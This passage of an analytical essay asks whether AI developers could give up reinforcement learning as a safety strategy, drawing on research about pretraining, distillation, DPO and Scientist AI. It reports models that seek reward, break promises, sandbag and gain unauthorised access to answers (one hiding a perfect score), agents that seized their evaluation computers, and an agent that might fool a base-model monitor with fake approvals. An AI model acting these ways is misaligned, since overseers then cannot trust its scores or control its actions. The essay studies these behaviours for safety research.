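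Newer work adds text about how an AI ought to behave to the training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data that included about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems act well under pressure. They tested the models on scenarios with one acceptable choice and one misaligned choice, such as resisting shutdown. The added documents reduced the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on questions that had no matching documents. After identical instruction tuning and DPO, and with a prompt asking for good behaviour, the ordinary model made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the added documents. Adding the documents only in the last 10% of training gave most of the benefit, so a developer with an existing base model does not have to retrain it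 from scratch.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) found a stronger case for starting early. The researchers inserted short first-person reflections, based on a written set of values, into about 10% of the pretraining documents, then used supervised tuning to give the assistant the same character. Models given the reflections from the start of pretraining made better choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas than models given the same reflections at the end. The advantage was about 4 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 19 points for a 3-billion-parameter model that was also trained on five times as much text. Late insertion was at least as good for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The two studies tested different values with different questions, so they don't necessarily conflict.

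Another weakness of markers is that they share a channel with everything else the model reads. An ordinary model infers from the context what kind of text it is processing, so whoever writes the context can change that inference. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe such a model's prediction as an average over the possible kinds of text, weighted by how likely each kind is given the context. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model that receives a description of the coming text through a separate channel that the text can't alter. The channel carries a selection from 844 features, each marked as present or absent in the coming passage. After pretraining, they used only supervised tuning.

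To test the channel, they steered the new model towards a concept and had another model write prompt suffixes meant to cancel the steering. The concept kept 92% of its original score, compared with 26% when they steered Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by prompt. It kept 85% in a more demanding comparison with Pythia, an older model they had tuned specifically to follow steering instructions. The new model scored 35.0% on MMLU, compared with 38.6% for Pythia and 57.0% for Qwen. Qwen had over twenty times as much pretraining, so most of its lead on MMLU has nothing to do with the channel. They repeated a small labelled dataset nearly ten times, and labelling enough text for a single pass instead would take about half as much computation as the pretraining.

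These methods make a model more controllable but do little to help it solve problems. Tice and colleagues measured an average loss of up to 4 points across seven ability tests. So labelled pretraining may replace some of the RL that developers use to shape an assistant's conduct, but not the RL that makes it good at mathematics or long tasks.

All of these methods keep the standard form of prediction except steering through Castillo and colleagues' separate channel, and even that model predicts text, from text plus a description. But the added training text changes what the models predict. Tice and colleagues generated their documents with tuned models, including GPT-5 Mini, and Minder and colleagues had a Qwen model write the reflections. Someone who follows Hubinger and colleagues in wanting a forecaster of humans would be adding billions of tokens by and about AIs. If real AIs behave worse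 than those in the documents, the model will also forecast AIs less accurately.

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) describes a method that is closer to reinforcement learning (RL). It continues the pretraining of a 1.4-billion-parameter model to improve quality, factual accuracy and safety. Training on rewritten continuations with the ordinary loss improved safety but not overall quality. Other versions train the model on continuations it generated itself. If a score decides which of those it learns from, the method is effectively RL, even though it is called pretraining.

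### Tuning on a small set of examples

Instruction tuning can start from a finished base model and may need little data. In 2023 the LIMA project ("Less Is More for Alignment") tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen requests and responses. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, the idea was that a model gains almost all its knowledge in pretraining, so a few examples should be enough to bring out good answers. Researchers call this the superficial alignment hypothesis.

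Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, showed that the tuning examples don't need to contain instructions. They tuned Llama-2-7B on LIMA's responses without the requests. In comparisons judged by another model, its answers beat those of a normally tuned version 43% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. The untuned model won 2.4% of the time against the same version. Before any tuning, Llama-2-7B already assigned the right response a higher probability than a response to some other request in 80% of cases. It failed to answer because it assigned other kinds of text an even higher probability.

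Tuning on a single narrow task had a similar but weaker effect. A model trained only on writing poems from titles won 23% of the time, and it wrote ordinary recipes and biographies when asked. Training on chess games had no effect. Hewitt and colleagues also wrote three rules by hand: make the end of the text gradually more likely, penalise repetition, and adjust the probabilities of 15 words. Multiplying these into the untuned model's predictions brought its win rate to 24%. This requires no training, so a user under the strictest policy could do it during sampling.

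Tuning on a small set of examples therefore mostly gets the model to answer. It is less clear how far it can improve answers to hard questions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) compares a base model's score on a task with the compressed size of everything needed to adapt it, whether a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. An adaptation of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), the size of a short paragraph, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2% on GSM8K. None of the base models in the study had scored above 29.6% before adaptation. An adaptation of 151 kilobytes raised Olmo 3 only to 78.4%, and much larger ones brought no substantial improvement.

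SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, reached at most 58.4% on GSM8K when adapted from its pretrained version and 82.8% when adapted from its post-trained version. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, the figures were 49.6% and 70.5%. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of general post-training, because SmolLM3's post-training had included practice data for both tests. It still suggests that a small set of examples gives a model an assistant's manner much more easily than an assistant's reliability.

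Hubinger and colleagues think this kind of supervised tuning is mostly fine for keeping the model a predictor, provided nobody has selected the model's own outputs by score. Hewitt and colleagues' results support this view slightly, because a change that three crude rules can partly imitate is unlikely to require a new goal. Their results also show that a developer can turn a base model into an assistant by accident. Someone who tunes a base model on poetry may still think of it as a base model, but it will no longer reliably continue a list of requests with another request.

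### Imitating a model trained with RL

The most effective way to avoid RL is to let somebody else do it. A developer takes a reasoning model, has it write out full solutions, and trains a base model on them with the next-token loss. This is called distillation. DeepSeek did it with R1, a model it had trained by RL, and Venhoff and colleagues' tests include both the resulting models and others that learned by RL directly. These are their scores on MATH500:

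| Base model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Imitation of R1 | 66.5% | 93.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | RL | 39.1% | 58.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Imitation of R1 | 32.3% | 94.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL | 63.9% | 87.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Imitation of R1 | 61.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | RL | 61.1% | 95.8% |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison because both start from the same base model, and they show imitation doing as well as RL or slightly better. The smaller pairs start from different models, but Llama-3.1-8B's gain of more than 60 points is still far larger than any in this section without an RL-trained teacher. On this kind of mathematics, a developer can obey a rule against RL with almost no loss in performance.

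The rule then loses most of its purpose. RL made the teacher produce rewarded outputs more often, and the solutions are sampled from the teacher after that change. The next-token loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match those of the process that produced the text. A student that learned perfectly would therefore give the same outputs as the teacher on that kind of problem, and would copy any habits that earned reward for bad reasons. Keeping only the solutions with correct answers adds another round of selection.

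One can still describe the student as a predictor, but it predicts an RL-trained system, and Hubinger and colleagues wanted to predict humans. If Venhoff and colleagues are right that RL mostly reuses a base model's existing steps while imitation installs new ones, imitation also moves the student further from its base model than RL would have. Consistent with this, Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3 lost most of its variety when it trained on examples written by two other models. Imitation does avoid rewarding the student for its own trial and error, which matters to anyone worried about that process in particular.

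It has become ordinary to tune a model on the output of RL-trained models, and Inkling is an example. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by existing open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the final training phase. According to the machine-learning writer Raschka, post-training began with supervised tuning on this data. Moonshot's report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), lists RL on text and images among the techniques behind that model. So Inkling had learned from the output of an RL-trained model before its own RL began. Most of its post-training computation then went into RL, with more than 30 million sampled attempts. But if Thinking Machines had stopped after the supervised stage, it could truthfully have said that it had used no RL.

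A more substantive rule would also exclude data generated by RL-trained models. It would allow human-written examples but rule out much of the synthetic data developers now use, as well as any base model whose mid-training included reasoning traces from an RL-trained model. To follow it, a developer would have to know where all the training text came from, which is already hard to establish for web pages.

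### Where conditioning ends

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, make the case, mentioned earlier, that penalised RL is a kind of conditioning. With $\beta$ in place of $c$ for the weight of the penalty, the formula for its ideal end point is

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $p(x)$ is the starting model's probability for an output $x$, $r(x)$ is its reward, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof, which rewrites the training objective as

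$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The term $\beta \log Z$ doesn't depend on the trained model $\pi$, and the last divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so that is where the objective is highest.

Read as a Bayesian update, the formula treats $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ as the strength of the evidence for an output. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.1 and a reward of 1, and everything else has a reward of 0. With $\beta = 0.5$, its new probability is

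$$\frac{0.1\,e^{2}}{0.1\,e^{2} + 0.9} \approx 0.45$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the evidence favours the output by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to 1, and its probability rises above 0.999.

A user could get the same distributions without training. For $\beta = 0.5$, software would keep every rewarded output and a randomly chosen 14% or so (a fraction $e^{-2}$) of the others, so it would need about 4.5 draws for each output it kept. For $\beta = 0.1$, it would discard almost every unrewarded output and need about 10 draws. Penalised RL that reached its optimum would therefore give the same distribution as sampling with a checker, but would save the compute spent on discarded samples.

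Without the penalty, the model maximizes reward by giving all the probability to the output with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward. There is no sharp boundary between training with and without the penalty. As $\beta$ shrinks, the update increasingly behaves as if the evidence were certain, and the starting model matters less.

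Real training can miss the ideal end point for several reasons. The network may be unable to represent it exactly. RL also learns only from outputs it samples, so a rare good output may never get the boost the formula gives it, as in Clay and colleagues' experiments with the film quotation. Developers also usually stop before training has converged. Hubinger and colleagues note that, in practice, an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance. In one result they cite, the penalty yielded more of the measured reward for the same distance, but no more of what the reward was supposed to measure.

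A developer can also weaken the penalty through several rounds of training that each look like a modest update. If each round takes the previous round's model as its new starting point, the exponents add up, so five ideal rounds at $\beta = 0.5$ give the same result as one at $\beta = 0.1$.

Even a model that reached the end point exactly would match the formula only in its outputs. The formula doesn't describe how the network computes them, so it doesn't rule out a system that pursues reward. It also assumes that the reward is sound evidence. When the reward comes from a model of human preferences, training can produce outputs that exploit that model's mistakes, even if the update follows the formula correctly.

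DPO aims at the same end point from a fixed set of comparisons. Rearranging the formula gives the reward in terms of probabilities:

$$r(x) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(x)}{p(x)} + \beta \log Z$$

Subtracting the rewards of two responses to the same prompt cancels the term with $Z$. DPO can therefore adjust the model until the remaining difference fits people's choices, without a reward model or sampling. If the comparisons implied a reward difference of 1 and $\beta$ were 0.1, the preferred response would become 22,000 times more likely relative to the other, as in penalised RL.

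In practice, DPO has problems of its own. Its loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two responses compare, so training can reduce it by making both less likely, which shifts probability to responses that nobody has judged. When each pair has been judged only once, the preference looks unanimous, and the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses widens. Clay and colleagues also cite evidence that methods like DPO tend to concentrate probability on responses that were already likely.

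DPO is closer to penalised RL than to instruction tuning, although it is technically RL-free. Tests of random choices in the OLMo 2 family support this, since DPO moved the model further from the requested proportions than the later RL did. Anyone who gives up RL to keep a model close to prediction has as much reason to be wary of DPO. It remains an option for those who object only to a model learning from its own trial and error, provided the comparisons don't come from that model's own outputs.

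## Judging whether giving up reinforcement learning can work as a safety strategy

The methods that come closest to replacing RL also bring back much of what a rule against it should keep out. Anyone who wants the safety benefit therefore has to accept a real loss of ability. Whether that is a good trade depends on four premises:

1. A base model stays a predictor, even when it is very capable.
2. RL makes goal-directed or deceptive behaviour more likely.
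3. Predictors can do enough of the work that matters.
4. Enough developers would keep to the restriction.

The strategy needs all four claims to be true. If each had a 70% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four are true would be only 24%. They aren't fully independent, because developers would find RL easier to give up if predictors could do most of the same work. The claim about RL has the most evidence, and the claim about developers has the least.

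### Whether a base model stays a predictor

A predictor can write a hostile AI's lines without sharing its goals, as a novelist can write a murderer's. A different prompt can produce a different character, whereas a network with a hidden goal of its own might pursue it under every prompt. This distinction matters less when the model has access to something like a bank account, because its output can then do harm whether or not it shares the character's goals.

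Experiments by Tice and colleagues give some idea of which character a base model portrays when the prompt tells it that it is an AI assistant. Their ordinary base model made misaligned choices 45% of the time, which is close to the 50% expected from random choices, so the result may partly show that a small model had no strong preference. The changes in this rate are more informative. Removing documents about AI, about 9% of the pretraining data, lowered it to 31%, and on a second set of questions lowered it from 40% to 22%. Adding documents about misbehaving AIs raised the rate from 45% to 51% on the first set but made no difference on the second. So a base model's portrayal of an AI depends on what people have written about AIs. This is how a predictor should behave, but it is a poor reason to trust a base model as an assistant.

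Some unwanted behaviour in tuned models also begins before tuning. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied cases where a model gives up a correct answer because the user states a wrong one. To find which attention heads (the components that move information between positions in the text) contribute to this, they ran the tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B on science questions with and without the wrong opinion. They then copied each head's output from the run without the opinion into the run with it. If this pushed the model back towards the correct answer, the head had helped to produce the wrong one.

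This identified a group of heads that carry the user's opinion, and seven of the ten strongest were also among the ten strongest in the base model. But the tuned model's top ten had more than twice as much effect in that model as in the base model (0.116 against 0.051, where 1 means that copying one head fully restores the original answer). The heads that retrieve answers had hardly changed. Tuning therefore seems to have strengthened a mechanism that pretraining had already built. The comparison covers one model and all of its post-training, so it can't isolate the effect of RL. The mechanism is also less clearly a fault in the base model. A plain document has no user, so the researchers inserted a sentence asserting the wrong answer, and a good predictor should take account of what a document has just asserted.

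Stronger predictors might bring problems that today's don't have. Hubinger and colleagues point out that asking for excellent reasoning becomes riskier as AIs become better reasoners than people. Suppose AIs write 1% of the technical reports in some field, and an AI's report is 50 times as likely as a human's to be brilliant. A prompt that calls for a brilliant report then implies an AI author with probability

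$$\frac{0.01 \times 50}{0.01 \times 50 + 0.99} \approx 34\%$$

A user who wanted the best human researcher would get a prediction of a machine instead a third of the time. Hubinger and colleagues also worry that a predictor might treat a very unlikely prompt as a sign that somebody is simulating its data, or that it might search internally for an algorithm to help with a hard prediction and run one that has its own goals. A pure predictor would have no reason to avoid running such an algorithm, unlike an agent with good goals.

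Deception requires a model to understand its own situation, and researchers disagree somewhat about how much pretraining encourages this. Commenting on the online version of the paper by Hubinger and colleagues, Jacob Pfau objected that the more carefully developers select their data, the more a model gains from understanding how they do it. Hubinger agreed that such awareness has some value in pretraining, but thought it was more valuable in RL, where the model acts directly in the world. Neither offered measurements. In the paper, Hubinger and colleagues expect the safe period to end eventually, because a model that understands its place in the world makes better predictions.

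Base models are well calibrated on short answers, as one would expect of predictors, and none of these results requires a base model to have a goal of its own. But tests on present models can't establish what a much more capable base model would be like.

### What reinforcement learning adds to the risk

In theory, an agent that maximises long-term reward has an incentive to take control of whatever determines the reward. Cohen (2026), in *The loss of control of AI*, points out that complete control would require blocking human control. Pretraining creates no similar incentive, because the text already determines the right next token, whatever the model outputs.

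Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RL from human feedback, was sceptical of this kind of contrast in a 2023 exchange. Another participant argued that we know a base model optimises for prediction but don't know what a tuned model optimises for. Christiano answered that we know developers trained the base model for low loss and the tuned model for high reward, but we don't know what either network is optimising internally. He also didn't see what safety property a model loses when it predicts human demonstrators instead of internet text. This last point seems right for supervised tuning on human examples.

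There is a better reply for RL, which also came up in the exchange: the pretraining loss works against any hidden agenda. Suppose a word comes next 30% of the time in some context, and a network gives it 40% in order to steer the text. Its average loss rises by

$$0.3 \ln\frac{0.3}{0.4} + 0.7 \ln\frac{0.7}{0.6} \approx 0.02$$

so training pushes the probability back down. If steering the text earned a reward, RL would push it further up. But the correction works only on text like the training data. A network that predicted well there and pursued a goal elsewhere would escape it, which is the inner alignment problem again.

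The best evidence that RL does push models towards pursuing reward comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A grader is the process that scores a model's outputs, and they call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This is normally invisible. A model that follows the grader and a model that follows its developers' intentions do the same thing whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers, who work at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, separated the two as follows:

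1. They generated two sets of synthetic documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed.
2. They trained one copy of the model on each set.
3. They gave both copies a coding task that forced a choice between finishing the work and keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor, and counted the broken promises.

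The researchers trained the beliefs into the models because a capable model that reads an odd preference in its prompt may disbelieve it or realise it is being tested. The models were checkpoints from an RL run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken, grader rewards finishing | Promises broken, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
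|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Something similar happened with matters of taste, such as which quotation marks to use in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints leaned further towards the grader's supposed preference when it conflicted with what users or developers wanted. Much less changed between checkpoints when the documents set users against developers and involved no grader, so the later checkpoints weren't simply more suggestible. In another experiment, training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

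These results include no figure for the base model, because the early checkpoint had already undergone some RL. Safety training might also have changed the outcome, and the upward trend varied from task to task. The test cannot distinguish a model that pursues reward from one that forecasts what an RL-trained AI would do, although both would break the promise.

Reward-seeking is hard to train away because a model that correctly predicts the grader's preferences gets full reward. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score would look suspicious.

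*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents a series of public lectures that Christiano gave in November 2026, with a summary by Wiblin, a podcast host. Christiano sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and roughly even odds of one if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He concedes that no quantitative model supports these numbers. According to Wiblin's summary, current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them, and penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. One example is an incident at Hugging Face in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation. The remedies in the summary include transparency, shared safety standards, international coordination and slowing down,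 but not a return to untuned models.

RL can also make models behave better. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* recounts that RL from human feedback curbed chatbots' racist and misogynistic replies, though it could also make them far too agreeable. Some recent models seldom cheat in tests. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that, on a 25-scenario benchmark from the security start-up Gray Swan, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did so 4.1% of the time, while models from several other companies had double-figure rates. RL is now a standard part of training such models, so the differences probably depend a lot on how each company does it.

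Even a low rate of cheating adds up. If an agent has 50 chances to cheat in a day and takes each one with a probability of 0.8%, it will cheat at least once on 33% of days. At 4.1%, it will do so on 88% of days. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Højmark and colleagues print a transcript in which GPT-5.5 treats a conflict between what the grader prefers and what users prefer as a test, and submits the code that users would prefer.

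Developers can also change what RL rewards. Booth describes a method from the start-up Goodfire that rewards a model both for getting the right answer and for reaching it in an acceptable way. The signal for the latter comes from a probe, a tiny model that reads the larger one's activations. In one experiment, ordinary RL taught models to open a file of answers almost every time, even though their instructions forbade it. Goodfire says its method sharply reduces cheating, but has tried it only on models about 1/300 the size of the leading ones. A model rewarded for satisfying a probe may also learn to fool it, a worry raised in the 2023 exchange.

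RL-trained models have not yet caused a catastrophe, but this is weak evidence about their goals. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and not because of safeguards or alignment training. If so, there is less reason for reassurance as the models become more capable.

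RL clearly can make a model more reward-seeking, but it is much less clear how much giving it up would reduce the overall risk. Finding out would require comparing an RL-trained model with an equally useful one that had neither undergone RL nor learned from a model that had. For long tasks with tools, such a model may not exist.

### Whether predictors can do enough

In their 2023 case for competitiveness, Hubinger and colleagues hoped that careful conditioning could bring out almost any ability a model has, up to what they call the "max human" level. This level covers any task that some group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. The method fails above that level because they allow the predictor to forecast only humans. They hoped that the first AI systems able to transform the world would fall below that level, and that people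 could use them to learn how to align the next ones.

AI may already be near that ceiling in some fields. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano argued that AI-driven advances in mathematics in October 2026 surpassed those of the previous decade. A large enough group of ideal mathematicians might have made the same advances in five years, but not in a month.

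Most agents plan, but Hubinger and colleagues argue that a predictor can also supply plans by predicting people who plan. They see a harder problem in how a model directs its own computation, because some of its capacity goes to predicting details that don't matter to the user, such as which synonym an author would pick. A prompt that fixes the format and voice makes those details easier to predict and frees capacity for the rest of the task.

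Written reasoning is more difficult. Hubinger and colleagues think it highly likely that competitive use of a predictor will require step-by-step reasoning, and they want the predicted reasoner to be human. But a person divides a problem into steps that suit a person. A mathematician might look up a theorem the model already knows, then do in their head a count that the model gets wrong. A prompt could ask for a human who plans around the model's strengths, but this makes the model more likely to predict an AI, or at least a world with AIs in it. Hubinger and colleagues call this a serious problem. RL on checkable tasks addresses the mismatch between human steps and the model's abilities by rewarding whatever way of reasoning works for the model. Venhoff and colleagues' steering experiments suggest that how to reason is much of what such RL teaches.

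A model that predicts helpful humans will also claim to be human if someone asks, which is awkward in a product. Hubinger and colleagues suggest having a second model rewrite its answers so that they read as coming from an AI. That is probably workable, but it adds another step that can go wrong.

Their argument that the method is cheap to implement rests partly on their 2023 claim that the vast majority of computation went into pretraining. In 2026, Tice and colleagues wrote that pretraining still typically takes most of the computation, citing reports on open models. Højmark and colleagues, however, say that the leading companies are continuing to scale up RL massively. Published figures for the best closed models are hard to find. Pretraining may still take most of the computation for many models, but it is no longer safe to assume that it takes the vast majority.

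The exact share of computation spent on RL matters less than it seems, because a developer that gives up RL can use that computation for pretraining. If a rival spends 30% of its computation on RL and the rest on pretraining, a developer with the same budget could do 43% more pretraining. Heavy spending on RL therefore doesn't prevent a developer from building a predictor, though it does suggest that companies expect RL to provide something that more pretraining wouldn't. A small share wouldn't prove that RL adds little, since InstructGPT's tuning took little computation and still made the model far more useful.

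It is also unclear whether conditioning would differ from RL in practice. Its safety advantage depends on people understanding what they are conditioning on. If someone tries 1,000 prompts and keeps the one with the best results without knowing why it worked best, they have applied about 10 bits of selection for high scores. That prompt might lead the model to forecast a helpful researcher, or an AI pretending to be helpful. Hubinger and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in RL, where several conditionals would earn the same reward.

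This objection shows that careless conditioning shares one of RL's problems, but trying prompts doesn't change the weights, and anyone can read the chosen prompt or go back to an earlier one. It also involves far less selection. Thinking Machines' RL for Inkling used more than 30 million attempts, and even a pass-or-fail grade can supply up to one bit of information per attempt. Still, a developer under pressure to match RL-trained rivals would keep searching for better prompts, and would probably understand the ones it chose less and less.

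Relying on predictors might also mean using more dangerous models. Suppose RL could make this year's model good enough to speed up safety research tenfold, while a predictor would have to be two generations more advanced to do the same. Developers who gave up RL would have to wait for the later model, which would be more capable and therefore riskier. Defenders of conditioning reply that larger models are coming anyway, so people should learn how to use them safely. That is a good reason to study conditioning, but it doesn't justify giving up RL on today's models.

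Whether giving up reinforcement learning can work as a safety strategy depends on which work matters. Predictors may be good enough for producing ideas, making short forecasts and judging other systems' outputs. They are probably furthest behind on long tasks that use tools, which are central to automating AI research. BetaKit describes such automation as a major goal of companies including OpenAI and Anthropic.

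### Whether developers would keep to the restriction

A company that gives up RL may make its own models safer, but doing so doesn't make a rival's agents safer. If six leading developers each independently had a 90% chance of keeping to the restriction, the chance that all six did would be only 53%. The real chance is surely lower, because each developer has more to gain from breaking the restriction when the others keep to it.

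Cohen reaches a similar conclusion about a wider group of remedies, including human imitation and myopia (training a system to care only about the near term). These remedies seem to unavoidably reduce capability, so he thinks international coordination will be necessary to prevent a race to the bottom. Christiano wants development to slow down, but he also acknowledges that people, companies and nations would run risks by not using powerful AI while others did.

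In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its RL, Axios reported. But a single company can stop part of its training for two weeks without losing much, so we can infer little from the pause about whether several companies would give up the method for years.

Even if every leading company complied, others could cheaply tune any base model whose weights were public, with or without RL. To keep its base model untuned, a developer would have to keep the weights private or offer only monitored access. But many safety researchers want more base models to be available.

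Untuned models also lack trained refusals, which give some protection against misuse. The milder policy of giving up only RL avoids most of this problem, because developers can teach refusals with supervised examples or in pretraining, as Maini and colleagues did. Under the strictest policy, a service would have to rely on separate filters and monitoring its customers.

Any binding agreement to give up RL would need a way to catch cheating, and there seems to be no tested scheme for doing so. Behavioural tests wouldn't be enough, because mid-training can teach a model the same habits as RL. Inspectors would do better to examine training code, logs and intermediate checkpoints, where RL shows up as graders, practice tasks and repeated cycles of sampling and updating the weights. RL is harder to detect from outside a data centre. Much of its computation goes into generating text, as it does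 when a company serves customers, so counting chips or measuring power use wouldn't reliably distinguish the two.

The rule would also have to cover close substitutes for RL. Training a model to imitate an RL-trained one would be the hardest to police, because inspectors would have to trace where an enormous amount of text came from. A lasting, industry-wide ban on RL therefore looks very unlikely, whatever its merits.

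### Scientist AI as another way to build a predictor

A developer who wants a predictor without goals doesn't have to start from an ordinary base model. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that a model trained to imitate human text may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, even before RL from human feedback makes matters worse. Their alternative, Scientist AI, would estimate whether statements are true instead of predicting what people would write. The plan has four parts:

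1. Software converts source texts into statements with a date and an origin. Most become records that somebody made a claim. Only things such as direct measurements, completed computations and proofs enter the data as facts.
2. A network learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true, given other statements.
3. For harder questions, a component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the system averages its estimates over them.
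4. Ordinary code, which people can audit, handles searches and other actions. A guardrail withholds any answer whose predicted harm is too high.

The training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning it never favours one version of the network over another because of what happens after people use the network's answers. This excludes RL that gives a model preferences about future states of the world. Scientist AI therefore gives up the kind of RL that worries Cohen, but it does so by using a new training objective rather than by leaving a language model untuned.

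Bengio and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The main idea is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. If a disaster needed 20 wrong answers, each with an independent probability of 5%, the chance of getting all 20 would be

$$0.05^{20} \approx 10^{-26}$$

But if a single flaw could cause all 20 errors, the chance might be as high as 5%. Bengio and colleagues argue that their training gives no systematic push towards such coordinated flaws, so the result depends heavily on whether this is true in a real network.

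The design is also unfinished. The paper states what the conversion of texts must achieve but gives no complete algorithm. Its guarantee is relative to what the data supports, so a hazard that the data doesn't reveal could still go undetected. It leaves out deliberate misuse and honest mistakes. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the non-profit where Bengio is scientific director, adds that the argument doesn't by itself cover larger agents built on the predictor. LawZero proposes experiments to test the assumptions.

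LawZero also says that this design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Cohen, who co-wrote the paper, had said in March 2026 that several ways of making AI safer seem to reduce capability. These views are compatible, because an accurate forecaster can still be much worse than an agent at completing tasks.

### Narrower uses

Research that compares base models with tuned ones is one use of predictors that needs no promise from anyone else. Chen and colleagues needed the base version of Llama, which Meta had published, to show that tuning had amplified the model's response to stated opinions. Running Højmark and colleagues' test on a base model would help show how much reward-seeking comes from RL. Such research is cheap and doesn't require the base model to be a good assistant, but it makes AI safer only if developers act on the results.

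A predictor could also be one trusted component in a system whose other parts have had RL. LawZero expects Scientist AI to monitor other companies' agents and block harmful actions. The guardrail in Bengio and colleagues' paper compares the odds of harm from acting with the odds of harm from abstaining, and withholds the output if the difference in log-odds exceeds a threshold $\alpha$. Suppose the chance of harm is 1% if the system acts and 0.1% if it doesn't:

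$$\ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} - \ln\frac{0.001}{0.999} \approx 2.3$$

With $\alpha = 2$, the guardrail would block the action. If acting carried a 0.5% chance of harm, the difference would be about 1.6, so the guardrail would allow the action.

An untuned base model could do a cruder version of this now. The prompt could be a log of an agent's actions, with a human reviewer's verdict after each one, and software could read off the probability the model assigns to the next verdict being unfavourable. The monitor would only need to judge the work, not do it, so competitiveness would be much less of a problem. Base models' calibration on short answers would help, and RL would not have taught the monitor to please anyone.

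But the agent's text would be part of the monitor's prompt. The agent might write that a reviewer has already approved the action, and Chen and colleagues' experiment shows that an unsupported claim can sway a base model. The software should therefore remove the agent's commentary and show only the commands and their results. Even then, a weak monitor may not understand what a stronger agent is doing.

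Giving up RL could instead be temporary. A developer might postpone further RL until it could measure reward-seeking reliably, or test every checkpoint and stop when the gap between the two sets of documents grew too large. In the o3 run, a limit of 30 points would have allowed the early checkpoint and ruled out the late one. Such a limit is easier to defend than a permanent ban because it responds to a measured problem and allows harmless RL. The developer would have to keep the test out of the training reward, or the model might learn to pass it.

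A pause would also leave developers with the same choice they faced at the start, unless an alternative to RL succeeds or they learn to do RL more safely. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Christiano says that RL from human feedback "will probably break down at some point" and that it is unclear which alternative will work. He puts his own research centre's chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%.
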